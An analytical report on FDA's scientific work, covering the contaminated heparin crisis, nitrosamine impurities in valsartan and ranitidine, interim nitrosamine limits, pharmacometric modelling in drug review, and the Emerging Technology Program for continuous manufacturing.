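Studies that do not depend on doctors' reports may give a better idea of the harm. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, compared 220 heart-surgery patients who had probably received contaminated heparin with 918 similar patients from other years at the same hospital. About 21 percent of the first group had a serious complication, such as a stroke or heart attack, compared with 12 percent of the second. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Other changes at the hospital over those years may also have contributed to the difference in complications.

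Most people who received the contaminated heparin had no obvious reaction, which helps explain why the contaminant went unnoticed for so long. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* points out that companies probably distributed millions of contaminated doses, while doctors reported only hundreds of reactions.

### Changing the tests and watching the supply

FDA asked USP to change the official tests, and in June 2008 USP added NMR and capillary electrophoresis. The second revision, in October 2009, replaced electrophoresis with a kind of chromatography that factory laboratories found more convenient and that could detect OSCS at 0.1 percent. It also replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's action through antithrombin. A third revision, which took effect in 2014, tightened the limits on other impurities and set limits on the length of heparin's chains,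 based on measurements of 122 samples by 21 laboratories.

NMR results normally take an expert to interpret, so USP's advisers simplified the process for factory staff. A technician has to find five groups of peaks that belong to heparin, then check that certain other regions are empty. The second step is especially useful because a peak there may reveal an impurity nobody has seen before. Szajek and colleagues do not think any other contaminant could get past the new tests, though many of them helped write or apply those tests.

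FDA's chemists continued to work on heparin after the crisis and developed faster screening methods. One detects OSCS by its effect on an enzyme used to copy DNA, and could also work on heparin-coated medical devices. Szajek and colleagues cite 18 papers from this research and say it provided much of the scientific basis for the new official tests.

The case therefore supports keeping government scientists who can investigate a crisis and improve the tests afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prevent one. FDA had allowed Baxter to use the Chinese plant without inspecting it, because staff confused it with a similarly named one. FDA had not inspected any other Chinese heparin company in the 20 months before the crisis either. An inspection might have shown that the plant could not trace its suppliers properly, but it probably would not have found OSCS, which the official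 tests did not detect and which had most likely entered the heparin before it reached the plant.

FDA inspected 11 Chinese heparin companies during the crisis and the 20 months after it. Two consolidators refused to give inspectors full access, and one of them would not show its laboratory or records. FDA recorded both inspections as needing no action. Officials told GAO that a refusal was not usually enough to justify stopping a company's shipments. Congress strengthened FDA's powers over foreign suppliers in 2012.

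Testing at the border gave more direct protection. From March 2008, FDA tested all imported heparin ingredient unless the American buyer had promised to use the new methods itself. By June 2010 it had collected 141 samples, and three contained OSCS. One came from a shipment of crude heparin in December 2008, more than six months after FDA had decided the crisis was over. Border testing worked because FDA now knew to look for OSCS, whereas it did not know to look for nitrosamines, a group of probable carcinogens, when they turned up in blood-pressure pills ten years later.

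## Nitrosamines in valsartan and ranitidine

Valsartan treats high blood pressure and heart failure. In June 2018 FDA learned that some generic versions contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Unlike the contaminant in heparin, the NDMA had not been added on purpose, but the contaminated drug had also passed the official tests. A year later an online pharmacy reported very large amounts of NDMA in the heartburn drug ranitidine, and FDA's chemists had to work out how much the tablets actually contained.

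### How NDMA got into valsartan

NDMA is one of the nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that form when an amine, a common type of nitrogen compound, reacts with nitrous acid. Nitrite salts turn into nitrous acid in acidic conditions. For NDMA, the amine is dimethylamine:

(CH₃)₂NH + HNO₂ → (CH₃)₂N–NO + H₂O

People already consume a little NDMA in water and in foods such as bacon and smoked meat. Regulators worry about NDMA because it can damage DNA, so it may do harm at much lower levels than most impurities in drugs.

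The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceuticals (ZHP) made the active ingredient for several American sellers of valsartan. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* dates the process change that introduced the impurity to 2012. One step in making valsartan uses an azide, a toxic chemical, and ZHP destroyed the leftover azide with nitrite and acid. The new process also used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down and release dimethylamine. Nitrite and dimethylamine, which form NDMA, could then end up in the same vessel.

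Some contamination came from recycled solvent. FDA's *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* (2019) describes an inspection of Lantech, an Indian company that cleaned used solvent for valsartan makers to reuse. The recovered solvent contained NDEA, a compound closely related to NDMA, so it could have contaminated a manufacturer's valsartan even if the manufacturer's own chemistry was safe.

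### Why FDA had missed it

ZHP detected the NDMA itself. On June 19, 2018, Prinston Pharmaceuticals, which sold valsartan made with ZHP's ingredient, told CDER that it had stopped production. FDA soon learned that a foreign regulator was already considering a recall.

That August, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and CDER head Janet Woodcock explained in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* why the agency had not found the impurity first. They said FDA's chemists examine applications and proposed manufacturing changes for steps that might create dangerous by-products. Inspectors can also read a company's records of its impurity tests. But companies test for the impurities they expect, and none expected NDMA, so there were no results for inspectors to read. Standard methods also detect NDMA poorly, as BioPharma Dive reported, so repeating the official tests would have helped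 no more than with heparin.

Gottlieb and Woodcock added that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. That may be true of the process as a whole, but the reaction between an amine and nitrous acid is textbook chemistry. A chemist who asked whether the solvent could release an amine might have predicted the result. FDA later told ZHP that its failure to do so violated good manufacturing practice, even though the company may have been following "current industry practice." It is hard to hold ZHP to that standard and excuse FDA's own chemists, although they had much less time to think about any one process, since FDA receives more than 5,000 quality-related change requests a year.

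Bench research might have helped a reviewer notice the danger, but only if it happened to involve this kind of chemistry. CDER's drug-testing laboratory in St. Louis developed a test for NDMA within about two months of being told what to look for.

### Test methods and recalls

FDA announced the first valsartan recalls on July 13, 2018. Meanwhile, the St. Louis laboratory was collecting samples of all the valsartan sold in the United States and developing a test. FDA published the method on August 22, 64 days after Prinston's report.

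The method was a form of gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. A technician heats the sample in a sealed vial until the NDMA evaporates, then draws off some of the vapor. The instrument separates the chemicals in the vapor and identifies each by the mass of its molecules and their fragments. Heating extracts NDMA well from valsartan tablets, but it later caused problems in testing ranitidine.

The first method measured only NDMA. After NDEA also turned up in ZHP's valsartan, FDA redeveloped the test to measure both and published the new version on October 11. Five days later it added a method that injects liquid instead of vapor. After a third nitrosamine, NMBA, appeared in losartan, another blood-pressure drug, FDA published more methods in April 2019. Any company or foreign regulator could use these methods, but FDA told companies to validate them before relying on the results in a submission.

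The laboratory's results helped widen the recalls. FDA's testing confirmed NDMA in tablets from Torrent, an Indian company that had used ZHP's ingredient, and NDEA in a company's irbesartan, the first drug of this type other than valsartan found to be contaminated. Some companies found contamination through their own tests, including Hetero Labs, which used a process similar to ZHP's and reported NDMA above the acceptable level. In September, FDA blocked imports of ZHP's ingredients and of finished drugs that contained them.

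### Setting a limit

In December 2018 FDA published interim limits for the whole class of blood-pressure drugs. It set the acceptable intake of NDMA at 96 nanograms a day, an amount it estimated would cause about one extra cancer among 100,000 people who took it daily for 70 years.

A laboratory measures the concentration of NDMA in a tablet, so FDA had to convert the daily amount:

limit in parts per million = acceptable intake in nanograms ÷ highest daily dose in milligrams

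A milligram is a million nanograms, so one nanogram per milligram is one part per million. For a drug with a highest daily dose of 300 milligrams, the limit is 96 nanograms ÷ 300 milligrams = 0.32 parts per million. The limits for NDEA are lower because FDA considers it more potent.

| Drug | Highest daily dose | NDMA limit | NDEA limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candesartan | 32 mg | 3.0 ppm | 0.83 ppm |
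| Losartan | 100 mg | 0.96 ppm | 0.27 ppm |
| Irbesartan | 300 mg | 0.32 ppm | 0.088 ppm |
| Valsartan | 320 mg | 0.3 ppm | 0.083 ppm |
| Eprosartan | 800 mg | 0.12 ppm | 0.033 ppm |

NDMA at 1 part per million would be acceptable in candesartan but more than three times the limit in valsartan, because patients take ten times as much valsartan.

FDA temporarily tolerated levels below these limits because it feared a shortage. By the end of August 2018, companies were recalling more than half of the valsartan products on the market. Untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke, so FDA told patients to keep taking even recalled pills until they had a replacement.

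Losartan was in such short supply by March 2019 that FDA temporarily allowed some companies to sell it with up to 9.82 parts per million of NMBA, about ten times the normal limit. FDA expected to need this exception for about six months. A patient on the highest dose of losartan would take in up to 982 nanograms of NMBA a day. Over six months, that is about 7 percent of what someone would get from 96 nanograms a day for 70 years. If risk depends on the total amount, it was sensible to accept this exposure to keep losartan available.

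FDA has since decided that NMBA is less dangerous than it assumed in 2019, when it had little time to study the chemical and treated it as equal to NDMA. It now recommends a limit of 1,500 nanograms a day, or 15 parts per million in losartan. In early 2019 Torrent, Hetero and Camber recalled about 200 lots of losartan for having more than 0.96 parts per million. Some of those lots might be acceptable today. FDA's precaution was reasonable, but it made the shortage worse.

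### The estimate of cancer risk

The FDA estimated in July 2018 that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated valsartan every day for four years, one of them might develop a cancer they would not otherwise have had. The FDA used four years because ZHP's records suggested that the impurity had been in products on the American market for that long.

The estimate is a worst case. It assumes the patient took 320 milligrams a day, every pill came from an affected batch, and the contamination was at its highest level throughout. FDA said in 2019 that the vast majority of exposed patients received much less.

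If risk is proportional to total dose, a risk of 1 in 8,000 implies that the valsartan patients took in roughly 21 micrograms of NDMA a day, about 219 times the limit. That risk is 12.5 times the 1 in 100,000 that FDA considers acceptable, and the patients would have reached it in 4 years instead of 70 (12.5 × 70 ÷ 4 ≈ 219). By FDA's figures for food, a pound of bacon contains about a third of a microgram, so a patient would have to eat about 60 pounds a day to get as much.

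FDA based the estimate on animals that had received far more NDMA than any patient, so it had to infer the risk at much lower doses, the problem that NCTR's megamouse experiment had tried to solve. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because about one in three Americans gets cancer at some point, or nearly 2,700 out of 8,000, and no study of patients could reliably detect one additional case.

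### Valisure's test of ranitidine

Ranitidine, best known as Zantac, was one of the country's most familiar heartburn drugs and was available without a prescription. Sharecast's *FDA warns against impurities in Zantac and its generic versions*, citing Bloomberg, reported that FDA began its review after an online pharmacy that tests every drug it dispenses found high levels of NDMA.

The pharmacy, Valisure in Connecticut, petitioned FDA in September 2019 to have ranitidine recalled. It reported more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA per tablet, over 30,000 times the daily limit. If the figure had been right, a tablet with 150 milligrams of ranitidine would also have contained about 3 milligrams of the carcinogen NDMA, equal to 2 percent of the ranitidine's weight.

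FDA announced on October 2 that the test had produced most of the NDMA. Valisure had heated its samples, as FDA's published method for valsartan requires. Ranitidine reacts differently to heat because its molecule contains both a dimethylamine group and a nitro group, so it can supply both parts of NDMA as it breaks down. FDA said this made its valsartan method unsuitable for ranitidine.

FDA recommended liquid chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry instead. A technician dissolves the tablet, and the instrument separates the chemicals in the liquid without the heat that creates NDMA. With this method, FDA found much less NDMA than Valisure had, and foreign regulators using similar methods also found low levels. On October 23 FDA published a second method for a more widely available instrument, so that more companies could run the test.

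Valisure had suspected the heat too. It also tested ranitidine at body temperature in simulated stomach fluid, and found NDMA when it added a lot of nitrite but not when it added none. The company was therefore more careful than readers might assume from its headline number, but that number was wrong by a very wide margin and frightened patients.

Although FDA's results were lower, some samples still exceeded 0.32 parts per million, and companies recalled their products throughout the autumn. In November FDA compared the levels it had found with those in grilled and smoked meats. It did not advise everyone to stop taking ranitidine, but said people could consider other heartburn drugs, several of which had shown no NDMA in its tests.

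### Storage and the 2020 withdrawal

On December 4, 2019, FDA asked manufacturers to test every lot of ranitidine for NDMA before selling it and to hold back any lot that exceeded the limit. This did not work because the amount of NDMA changed after the tablets left the factory.

On April 1, 2020, FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market. Information from outside laboratories had prompted the agency to run new tests, which confirmed that NDMA increased even under normal storage conditions. It increased significantly at higher temperatures, including those that tablets might reach during shipping or in a customer's home. Older tablets contained more NDMA. Woodcock said that many of the samples FDA tested had acceptable levels, but that the agency could not know how, or for how long, any particular package had been stored.

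Valisure was right that ranitidine was unstable and that this made it different from valsartan, where a manufacturer could remove the NDMA by changing its process. The heat that ruined Valisure's measurement had sped up the breakdown of ranitidine into NDMA, which also happened slowly on the shelf. FDA was right about how much NDMA the tablets contained when it tested them, but that result was not enough to show whether they would still be safe months later.

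The in-house laboratory was valuable because it could quickly tell a real impurity from one created by the test. Its chemists had spent the previous year measuring nitrosamines, so FDA did not have to choose between believing Valisure and believing the manufacturers. Otherwise, it might have told millions of people that they had been swallowing milligrams of a carcinogen, or dismissed the whole complaint once the reported amount proved absurd. But outsiders were the first to report both problems, the NDMA and later the effect of storage. FDA could have tested old and heated tablets in the autumn of 2019, since it already knew that heat turned ranitidine into NDMA.

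### The trial in healthy volunteers

Another concern was that ranitidine might turn into NDMA inside the body, especially when taken with foods high in nitrite. By December 2019, FDA's laboratory work indicated that this did not happen in typical stomach conditions. The agency still advised people taking ranitidine to limit processed meats, and it planned a study in humans.

FDA scientists published the results of a crossover trial in *JAMA* in 2021. They gave 18 healthy volunteers ranitidine on some days and a placebo on others, with meals high or low in cured meat. Comparing each person on ranitidine with the same person on placebo reduced the effect of differences between people. Ranitidine did not significantly increase the amount of NDMA in the volunteers' urine with either diet.

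The trial was small and tested single doses in healthy people, but it is good evidence that the body does not turn large amounts of ranitidine into NDMA. It did not undermine the withdrawal, which FDA had based on NDMA forming in tablets during storage. A company had little reason to run such a trial once it could no longer sell the drug, so FDA was well placed to answer the question.

### Nitrosamines made from the drug itself

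Many drugs are amines or contain amine fragments. They can react with traces of nitrite in a tablet's inactive ingredients to form a nitrosamine that closely resembles the drug. Each such nitrosamine is generally unique to one drug, so there is often no animal study from which to calculate a limit.

In August 2023 FDA began recommending limits for nitrosamines based on their chemical structure. FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* sorts the compounds into five categories of predicted potency. The limit is 26.5 nanograms a day for the most potent category, 100 for the second, 400 for the third and 1,500 for the other two. When FDA has data on the compound itself or on a similar one, it uses that data instead. For example, it based the limit for the nitrosamine from the antidepressant fluoxetine on data for a carcinogen found in tobacco.

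A company that thinks a limit is too strict can do its own safety tests, usually starting with the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical to see whether it causes mutations. The standard test can miss some nitrosamines that become dangerous only after liver enzymes act on them. FDA therefore recommends a version with more liver extract, from both rats and hamsters. It based the test conditions partly on experiments at NCTR, so companies and reviewers use that work directly.

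Companies have had difficulty meeting the limits. FDA asked them to assess their products for drug-related nitrosamines by November 1, 2023, and to finish testing and submit any necessary changes by August 1, 2025. *Nitrosamine Impurities* reports that FDA refused companies' requests for more time for risk assessments, partly because it had already let them sell batches above the limits to prevent shortages. But in June 2025, FDA conceded that not every company could meet the August deadline and accepted progress reports from those that couldn't.

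It also set higher interim limits for some drugs to keep them available. These were among the ones in force in February 2026:

| Drug | Recommended limit for its nitrosamine | Interim limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (antidepressant) | 100 ng/day | 600 ng/day |
| Ciprofloxacin (antibiotic) | 1,500 ng/day | 12,000 ng/day |
| Fluoxetine (antidepressant) | 100 ng/day | 7,200 ng/day |
| Protriptyline (antidepressant) | 26.5 ng/day | 3,000 ng/day |

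Most of the interim limits were due for reassessment on August 1, 2026. A participant in USP's nitrosamine forum reported that FDA had moved the date to August 1, 2027. Another complained that FDA still had not matched a study-based European limit for the nitrosamine from the glaucoma drug dorzolamide. FDA continues to add compounds to its list, most recently on July 24, 2026, according to Emery Pharma's *FDA's Latest Nitrosamine Guidance* (2026).

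At a conference in April 2026, FDA chemist Yuanling Liang described common faults in companies' applications (Liang, 2026, *FDA Nitrosamine Updates and Issues Observed*). Liang said some companies test finished batches without addressing why the nitrosamine forms. FDA wants them to prevent it from forming, which is a sensible lesson to draw from ranitidine. FDA also rejects the argument that a higher limit is safe because patients will take the drug for only part of their lives. It used much the same argument for losartan in 2019, but only to cover a temporary shortage.

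### The request to disclose what companies report

When several companies make the same drug, one may discover a nitrosamine in it, or pay for a study of how dangerous the nitrosamine is, before the others know about it. FDA sees the information when the company submits it, but confidentiality can prevent the agency from telling the others or force it to wait.

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, FDA asked Congress to "confirm and expand" its power to disclose and use information about impurities from companies' submissions when it decides that doing so would benefit public health. The agency could then warn other manufacturers sooner, recommend limits based on the data, and share safety information with foreign regulators. FDA argues that companies would have more time to fix their products and be less likely to take them off the market.

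The proposal could also make companies less willing to pay for safety studies, since competitors would benefit from the results for free. FDA's summary does not mention compensation. Congress could reduce the problem by letting FDA publish the limit and the reasons for it while keeping the full study confidential.

The same budget request includes a proposal to clarify FDA's power to enforce the rules on manufacturing changes. Patients would not receive a drug made by a new process until the company had validated the process and, for a major change, FDA had approved it. This might help prevent another contamination like valsartan's, but only if someone at the company or FDA recognizes what impurities the new process could produce.

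## Expertise from company data and early meetings

FDA may not always be free to share what companies tell it, but its staff can still learn from it. Two CDER programs rely heavily on this. In one, reviewers use companies' trial results to model how a drug's effect depends on its dose. In the other, companies show FDA a new manufacturing method before they apply to use it. If a regulator can stay current without doing much laboratory research, these programs should provide some of the best evidence for it.

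### From dose to effect

Pharmacometrics is the use of mathematical models to analyze drugs, diseases and clinical trials. According to FDA's *Division of Pharmacometrics*, the people who do this at CDER include pharmacologists, statisticians, engineers and AI specialists. Their most important job is to help decide whether to approve a drug and what its label should tell doctors. They also advise companies on designing trials and do their own research, and they do nearly all of this work at a computer.

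They often start with the amount of drug in the blood, because two people who take the same dose can end up with very different levels. In someone who takes a drug regularly, the level is roughly

average blood level = amount absorbed per hour ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body rids of a drug each hour. If kidney damage halves a patient's clearance, the usual dose produces twice the usual level.

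The next step is to link the level to the effect. For many drugs, the link follows this curve:

*E* = *E*₀ + *E*max × *C*/(*EC*₅₀ + *C*)

*C* is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and *E* is the effect at that concentration. *E*₀ is the effect without the drug, such as the improvement patients show on a placebo, and *E*max is the most the drug can add. *EC*₅₀ is the concentration at which the drug adds half that maximum.

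If *C* equals *EC*₅₀, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), so the drug has 50 percent of its maximum effect. If the concentration triples, the fraction becomes 3/(1 + 3), or 75 percent, so three times as much drug produces only one and a half times the effect.

Side effects can follow the same kind of curve with a different *EC*₅₀. Suppose a side effect needs nine times the concentration to reach half of its own maximum:

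| Blood concentration | Wanted effect (% of maximum) | Side effect (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| *EC*₅₀ of the wanted effect | 50% | 10% |
| 3 times as high | 75% | 25% |
| 9 times as high | 90% | 50% |

The first tripling of the dose adds more benefit than harm, but the second adds more harm than benefit. A reviewer who has the curves for both benefit and harm might recommend the middle dose even if the company tested only the lowest and highest. *Impact of Pharmacometric Analysis on Drug Approvals and Therapeutics* (Jadhav, 2011) mentions a drug for which FDA limited the dose after a model predicted that 40 milligrams a day would affect the heart's electrical rhythm.

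These curves can mislead because a trial randomizes patients to doses but not to blood levels. If the sickest patients clear a drug slowly, they will have the highest levels and the worst results, so the drug may seem to stop working at high levels. A reviewer has to know enough about the disease to suspect this.

Jadhav, then a team leader in the division, described two cases in which models filled gaps in a company's trials. In the first, FDA wanted to know how to dose the epilepsy drug topiramate in young children taking it on its own. The reviewers assumed that a given blood level would work about equally well at different ages. They then simulated children from age 2 upward to find doses that would match the lowest blood levels older patients had between doses. FDA based its approval on these simulations.

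The second was boceprevir, a hepatitis C drug. The company had excluded from its main trials patients who had barely responded to earlier treatment with the standard drugs. FDA's reviewers looked for similar people in a trial of patients who had never been treated. Everyone in that trial took the standard drugs alone for the first four weeks, so the reviewers could identify the patients whose virus levels had hardly declined. More of these patients cleared the virus if they then added boceprevir than if they continued with the standard drugs alone.

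The reviewers tried two definitions of "hardly declined." The looser one, a fall of less than tenfold, included some people who would eventually have responded to the standard drugs, so it could overstate boceprevir's benefit. A cutoff of about threefold gave a more cautious estimate. Jadhav calculated that a new trial to answer the question would have needed 200 to 300 patients and taken 72 weeks.

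### What FDA can see that companies can't

A company knows its own drug better than FDA does, but FDA can see competitors' unpublished trials, which the company usually can't. FDA's modellers have used this access to change what the agency asks of companies.

*Role of Disease Models in New Drug Development and Approval* (Zhu, 2021) gives schizophrenia as an example. The division, which Zhu directs, used data from companies' past applications to model how adults with the disease fare over a typical six-week trial, with and without a drug. It then compared the model's predictions with the results of trials in adolescents. Adults and adolescents changed in much the same way over the six weeks, and the drugs' effects depended on blood level in a similar way in both groups.

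FDA concluded that a company with a drug that works like the existing ones does not have to prove again that it is effective in adolescents. The company has to measure the drug's blood levels in adolescents and study its safety, but it doesn't have to give some of them a placebo while they are acutely ill. FDA's comparison drew on six drugs, including risperidone, quetiapine and olanzapine. A company with only one of them could have made the comparison for its own drug but would have had little basis for claiming that the result applied to other drugs.

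Company data gives FDA a very good view of what industry has done over the past ten years, but it is less useful for new products that don't resemble earlier ones. If an antipsychotic works in a new way, FDA still expects the company to run a placebo-controlled trial in adolescents or include them in the adult trials, because the old data may not apply. The first gene therapy for a disease would pose a similar problem, since there may be no earlier applications to pool.

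Company data also may not exist for a rare disease. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles, FDA worked with other agencies and universities to model how long patients took to lose the ability to walk, using the records of 358 males born between 1982 and 2011. Boys with certain mutations could walk for longer. If a trial happened to put more of those boys in the treated group, a useless drug could seem to work, so Zhu suggested assigning patients to treatment separately within each genetic group.

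FDA can share what it learns this way without revealing any one company's results. In 2008 it put a library of its disease models online for drug developers, with a warning that the models "are never complete" and could be extended as new data arrived (FDA, 2008). In 2010 the division set goals of developing 5 disease models and training 20 specialists within ten years. It reports having developed 14 models and trained 91 people. At least five of the models date from before 2010, so the total slightly overstates progress toward the goal, though the remaining nine still exceed it.

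### How often the models mattered

FDA has surveyed its own staff about whether pharmacometric analyses affect decisions. *Impact of pharmacometric reviews on new drug approval and labeling decisions* (Bhattaram, Bonapace and colleagues, 2007) covered 31 new drug applications that had a pharmacometric review during 15 months in 2005 and 2006. For each application, the survey sought the views of the pharmacometrics reviewer, the main clinical pharmacology reviewer, that reviewer's team leader and a member of the medical team. The analyses ranked as important to the decision in more than 85 percent of the applications.

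*Impact of Pharmacometric Analyses on New Drug Approval and Labelling Decisions* (Lee, Garnett and colleagues, 2011) is a larger survey that covers 198 applications from 2000 to 2008. The number of pharmacometric reviews rose sharply over the period, as did the number that affected approval or labeling. FDA's modellers did their own analysis even when the company had not done one. By the division's count, more than half of the reviews influenced decisions on approval or safety.

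These figures are high, but they come from people judging their own work or that of close colleagues. In the first survey, three of the four viewpoints came from clinical pharmacology, the office that does the modelling. The survey also covered only applications that had a pharmacometric review, and staff presumably asked for one when they expected it to help. An analysis can also be "important" to a decision that would have been the same without it. Reviewers may cite a model because it supports what the trials had already shown.

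The medical team member's opinion is the most useful of the four, because that person had less reason to promote the modellers. A stronger test would be to have the medical team record its preferred decision and dose before seeing the model, then count how often the team changes its mind. Jadhav reported that demand for the reviews had grown about tenfold in roughly a decade. This suggests that medical reviewers found the work at least somewhat useful, though some of the growth may have come from companies submitting more models that FDA had to check.

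### Meetings about models

By the time a company applies for approval, it is too late to take more blood samples or test another dose. FDA therefore offers meetings on model-informed drug development, the use of models to plan trials and choose doses. The meetings are "paired" because a company gets two on the same question, so it can do more work in between.

CDER and CBER ran the program together as a pilot, and the user-fee agreement for fiscal 2023 to 2027 continued it. As of 2021, according to Zhu, a company could ask for a place at any time, and FDA expected to grant two to four requests a quarter. At that rate, at most 16 companies a year would get a place, so the meetings are a way to settle unusually hard questions. Most companies have to rely on ordinary meetings and published guidance.

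Outsiders can also bring FDA a method for general use. FDA has accepted a model of Alzheimer's disease submitted by the Coalition Against Major Diseases, and a statistical method for choosing doses submitted by Janssen and Novartis. FDA's own scientists modelled Alzheimer's too, so they had some experience with the problem.

The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and industry agree on shared technical guidelines, released a draft guideline on these models, ICH M15, in November 2024. Its risk-based approach is much like that of the V&V 40 standard for device simulations. A common guideline should spare companies from defending the same model differently in each country, but each regulator still needs someone who can judge whether the model is sound.

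### Bringing a new manufacturing method to FDA

Early contact matters even more in manufacturing, where a company may have to build a production line before knowing whether FDA will accept it. CDER created the Emerging Technology Program in 2014 for this reason. FDA acknowledges in *Emerging Technology Program (ETP)* that companies worried a new method would delay approval while assessors learned about it.

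To qualify, a technology must have the potential to improve a product's quality or safety and must involve something FDA has little experience reviewing or inspecting, according to FDA's *How to Participate in Emerging Technology Program (ETP)*. The company sends a proposal of no more than five pages explaining what is new about the method, and FDA replies within 60 days. The company can apply before it has chosen a drug.

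If FDA accepts the proposal, the company works with the Emerging Technology Team. Its members come from all the CDER offices that assess product quality and from the office that does inspections, and FDA can add other specialists. The team meets the company and may visit its plant to see the equipment. When the company applies, members of the team help assess the application and inspect the plant, so the people who judge the method have already spent time learning about it.

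Once FDA has approved several applications that use a technology, the team trains ordinary reviewers and hands future applications over to them. FDA calls this graduation. The first technology to graduate was continuous direct compression, a way of making tablets by feeding, mixing and pressing powder without a break. It entered the program in 2015 and graduated in October 2021.

FDA's *Graduated ETP Technology* limits the handover to immediate-release tablets containing at least 5 percent drug, among other conditions. Companies whose processes fall outside these limits must still go to the team. This seems a sensible way to spread expertise, because FDA can first give reviewers the cases it understands best.

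Industry has used the program steadily. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA had accepted 191 proposals by May 2026. Of these, 72 concerned continuous manufacturing, 25 concerned new methods of analysis, and 24 concerned ways of keeping products sterile. Only six concerned making drugs at several small sites or close to the patient.

### Continuous manufacturing

Drug companies traditionally work in batches. They mix a quantity of powder, stop, test it, perhaps store it or ship it elsewhere, and then start the next step. In continuous manufacturing, material flows from one step to the next while instruments monitor it. The oil and food industries have worked like this for decades. According to FDA, as cited in GAO's *Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a fully continuous process can finish a drug in days, compared with months for a batch process. A company that needs more tablets can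 run the line longer.

FDA had public health reasons to want this, since manufacturing faults cause many drug shortages. The FDA Science Board complained in 2015 that quality control in factories had not kept pace with advances in research and product development. Companies were slow to change, partly because they already owned batch equipment that worked.

Continuous manufacturing raised basic questions for reviewers, such as what counts as a batch. FDA's rules often refer to batches, for example when a company has to recall one, but a continuous line has no natural batches. Regulators agreed that a company could define a batch by the amount of material going in or coming out, or by the running time at a fixed rate. If a line produces 20 kilograms an hour, the company could define a batch as 100 kilograms or as five hours of production.

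A harder question is what to throw away when something goes wrong. Suppose a feeder supplies 20 percent too much drug for five minutes, and powder spends an average of five minutes in the mixer. If the mixer blends perfectly, the excess in the powder leaving it after *t* minutes is

20% × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/5))

The excess reaches 5 percent after about 1.4 minutes and 12.6 percent after five. When the feeder recovers, the excess takes another 4.6 minutes to fall back to 5 percent. If 5 percent is the most the company allows, it has to discard about eight minutes of production. If it discarded only the five minutes of the fault, it would waste acceptable tablets from the first 1.4 minutes and sell tablets over the limit from the 4.6 minutes after the feeder recovered.

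Real mixers are more complicated, so a reviewer has to judge whether the company's model of its equipment is accurate. *Removing Regulatory Hurdles for Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fisher, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 60 projects on advanced manufacturing, some done in FDA's laboratories and others by outsiders with FDA funding. They included models of mixing, of whole production lines, and of how a line responds to abnormal conditions. FDA's assessors used some of these models when they reviewed applications. Fisher and colleagues work at FDA and several ran these programs, so they are describing their own success, but using a model in a review is a more direct benefit than can be claimed for most of FDA's research.

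CDER researched advanced manufacturing well before it had many applications that used it. More than 10 percent of its active research projects dealt with advanced manufacturing, which fewer than 1 percent of drug applications used. If FDA had waited until these applications were common, it would have started the research after reviewers needed it, though someone who wants FDA to put review first could call the early work wasteful.

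FDA approved the first drug made by continuous production, Vertex's cystic fibrosis treatment Orkambi, in July 2015. In April 2016 it approved the first switch from batch to continuous production for a drug already on the market, the HIV treatment Prezista. The review took less than four months, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2017). Switching an existing drug is less risky because the company can keep selling the batch version if FDA objects. One company told GAO that it was switching its approved products one at a time.

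FDA did not publish draft guidance on continuous manufacturing until 2019, four years after the first approval, and an international guideline followed in 2022. Some companies complained to GAO that guidance arrived too late to help them. The early meetings partly made up for the delay, but only for companies in the program.

By May 2026, FDA had approved 17 drugs made by continuous manufacturing. That is a small number after 11 years, given that CDER approved more than 800 applications for brand-name and generic drugs in 2021. But the number isn't a good measure of FDA's expertise, because FDA doesn't control whether a new production line makes commercial sense.

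### Did the program make approval faster?

In 2022 FDA published an audit of its own record, hoping to reassure companies that continuous manufacturing would not slow them down. It compared six applications for continuously made tablets and other solid oral drugs with 134 for similar products made in batches. FDA had approved all six in the first round of review, on average nine months faster than the batch products. Their time from application to market was 12 months shorter.

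The advantage looks smaller in the full paper. *An audit of pharmaceutical continuous manufacturing regulatory submissions and outcomes* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an advantage in approval time of eight months when comparing averages, but three months when comparing medians. The advantage in time to market falls from 12 months to 4. A few batch applications that FDA turned down at first and approved much later would raise the batch average a great deal but barely change the median. The median is the safer guide because one side of the comparison has only six products.

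Even the three-month difference may have nothing to do with manufacturing. Four of the six drugs had breakthrough therapy designation, which speeds up FDA's review of drugs that seem much better than existing treatments for a serious disease. Such drugs often also qualify for priority review, whose target is four months shorter than the standard one. That alone could explain the difference. Companies that can afford a new kind of production line may also write better applications.

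The audit can't separate the effect of the Emerging Technology Program from that of the technology either, because every applicant that used continuous manufacturing had taken part in the program. It also included only approved drugs, so it would have missed any company that gave up on continuous manufacturing after a discouraging meeting or withdrew its application. The results show that a new method need not delay approval if the company consults FDA early, which was companies' main question, but they are weak evidence that early consultation makes review faster.

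GAO was not satisfied with the audit as a measure of the program. It pointed out that by October 2022 FDA had approved 16 applications that used some form of advanced manufacturing, and the audit's main comparison covered only five of them. All 16 had met FDA's deadlines. But CDER had no written goals for the program, so GAO recommended that it adopt some and measure its progress.

FDA agreed, and GAO has since closed the recommendation. One goal FDA adopted in 2024 was for team members to speak at five or more conferences or similar events each year. Talks are easy to count and may help companies learn about the program, but counting them doesn't show whether reviewers understand new technologies better.

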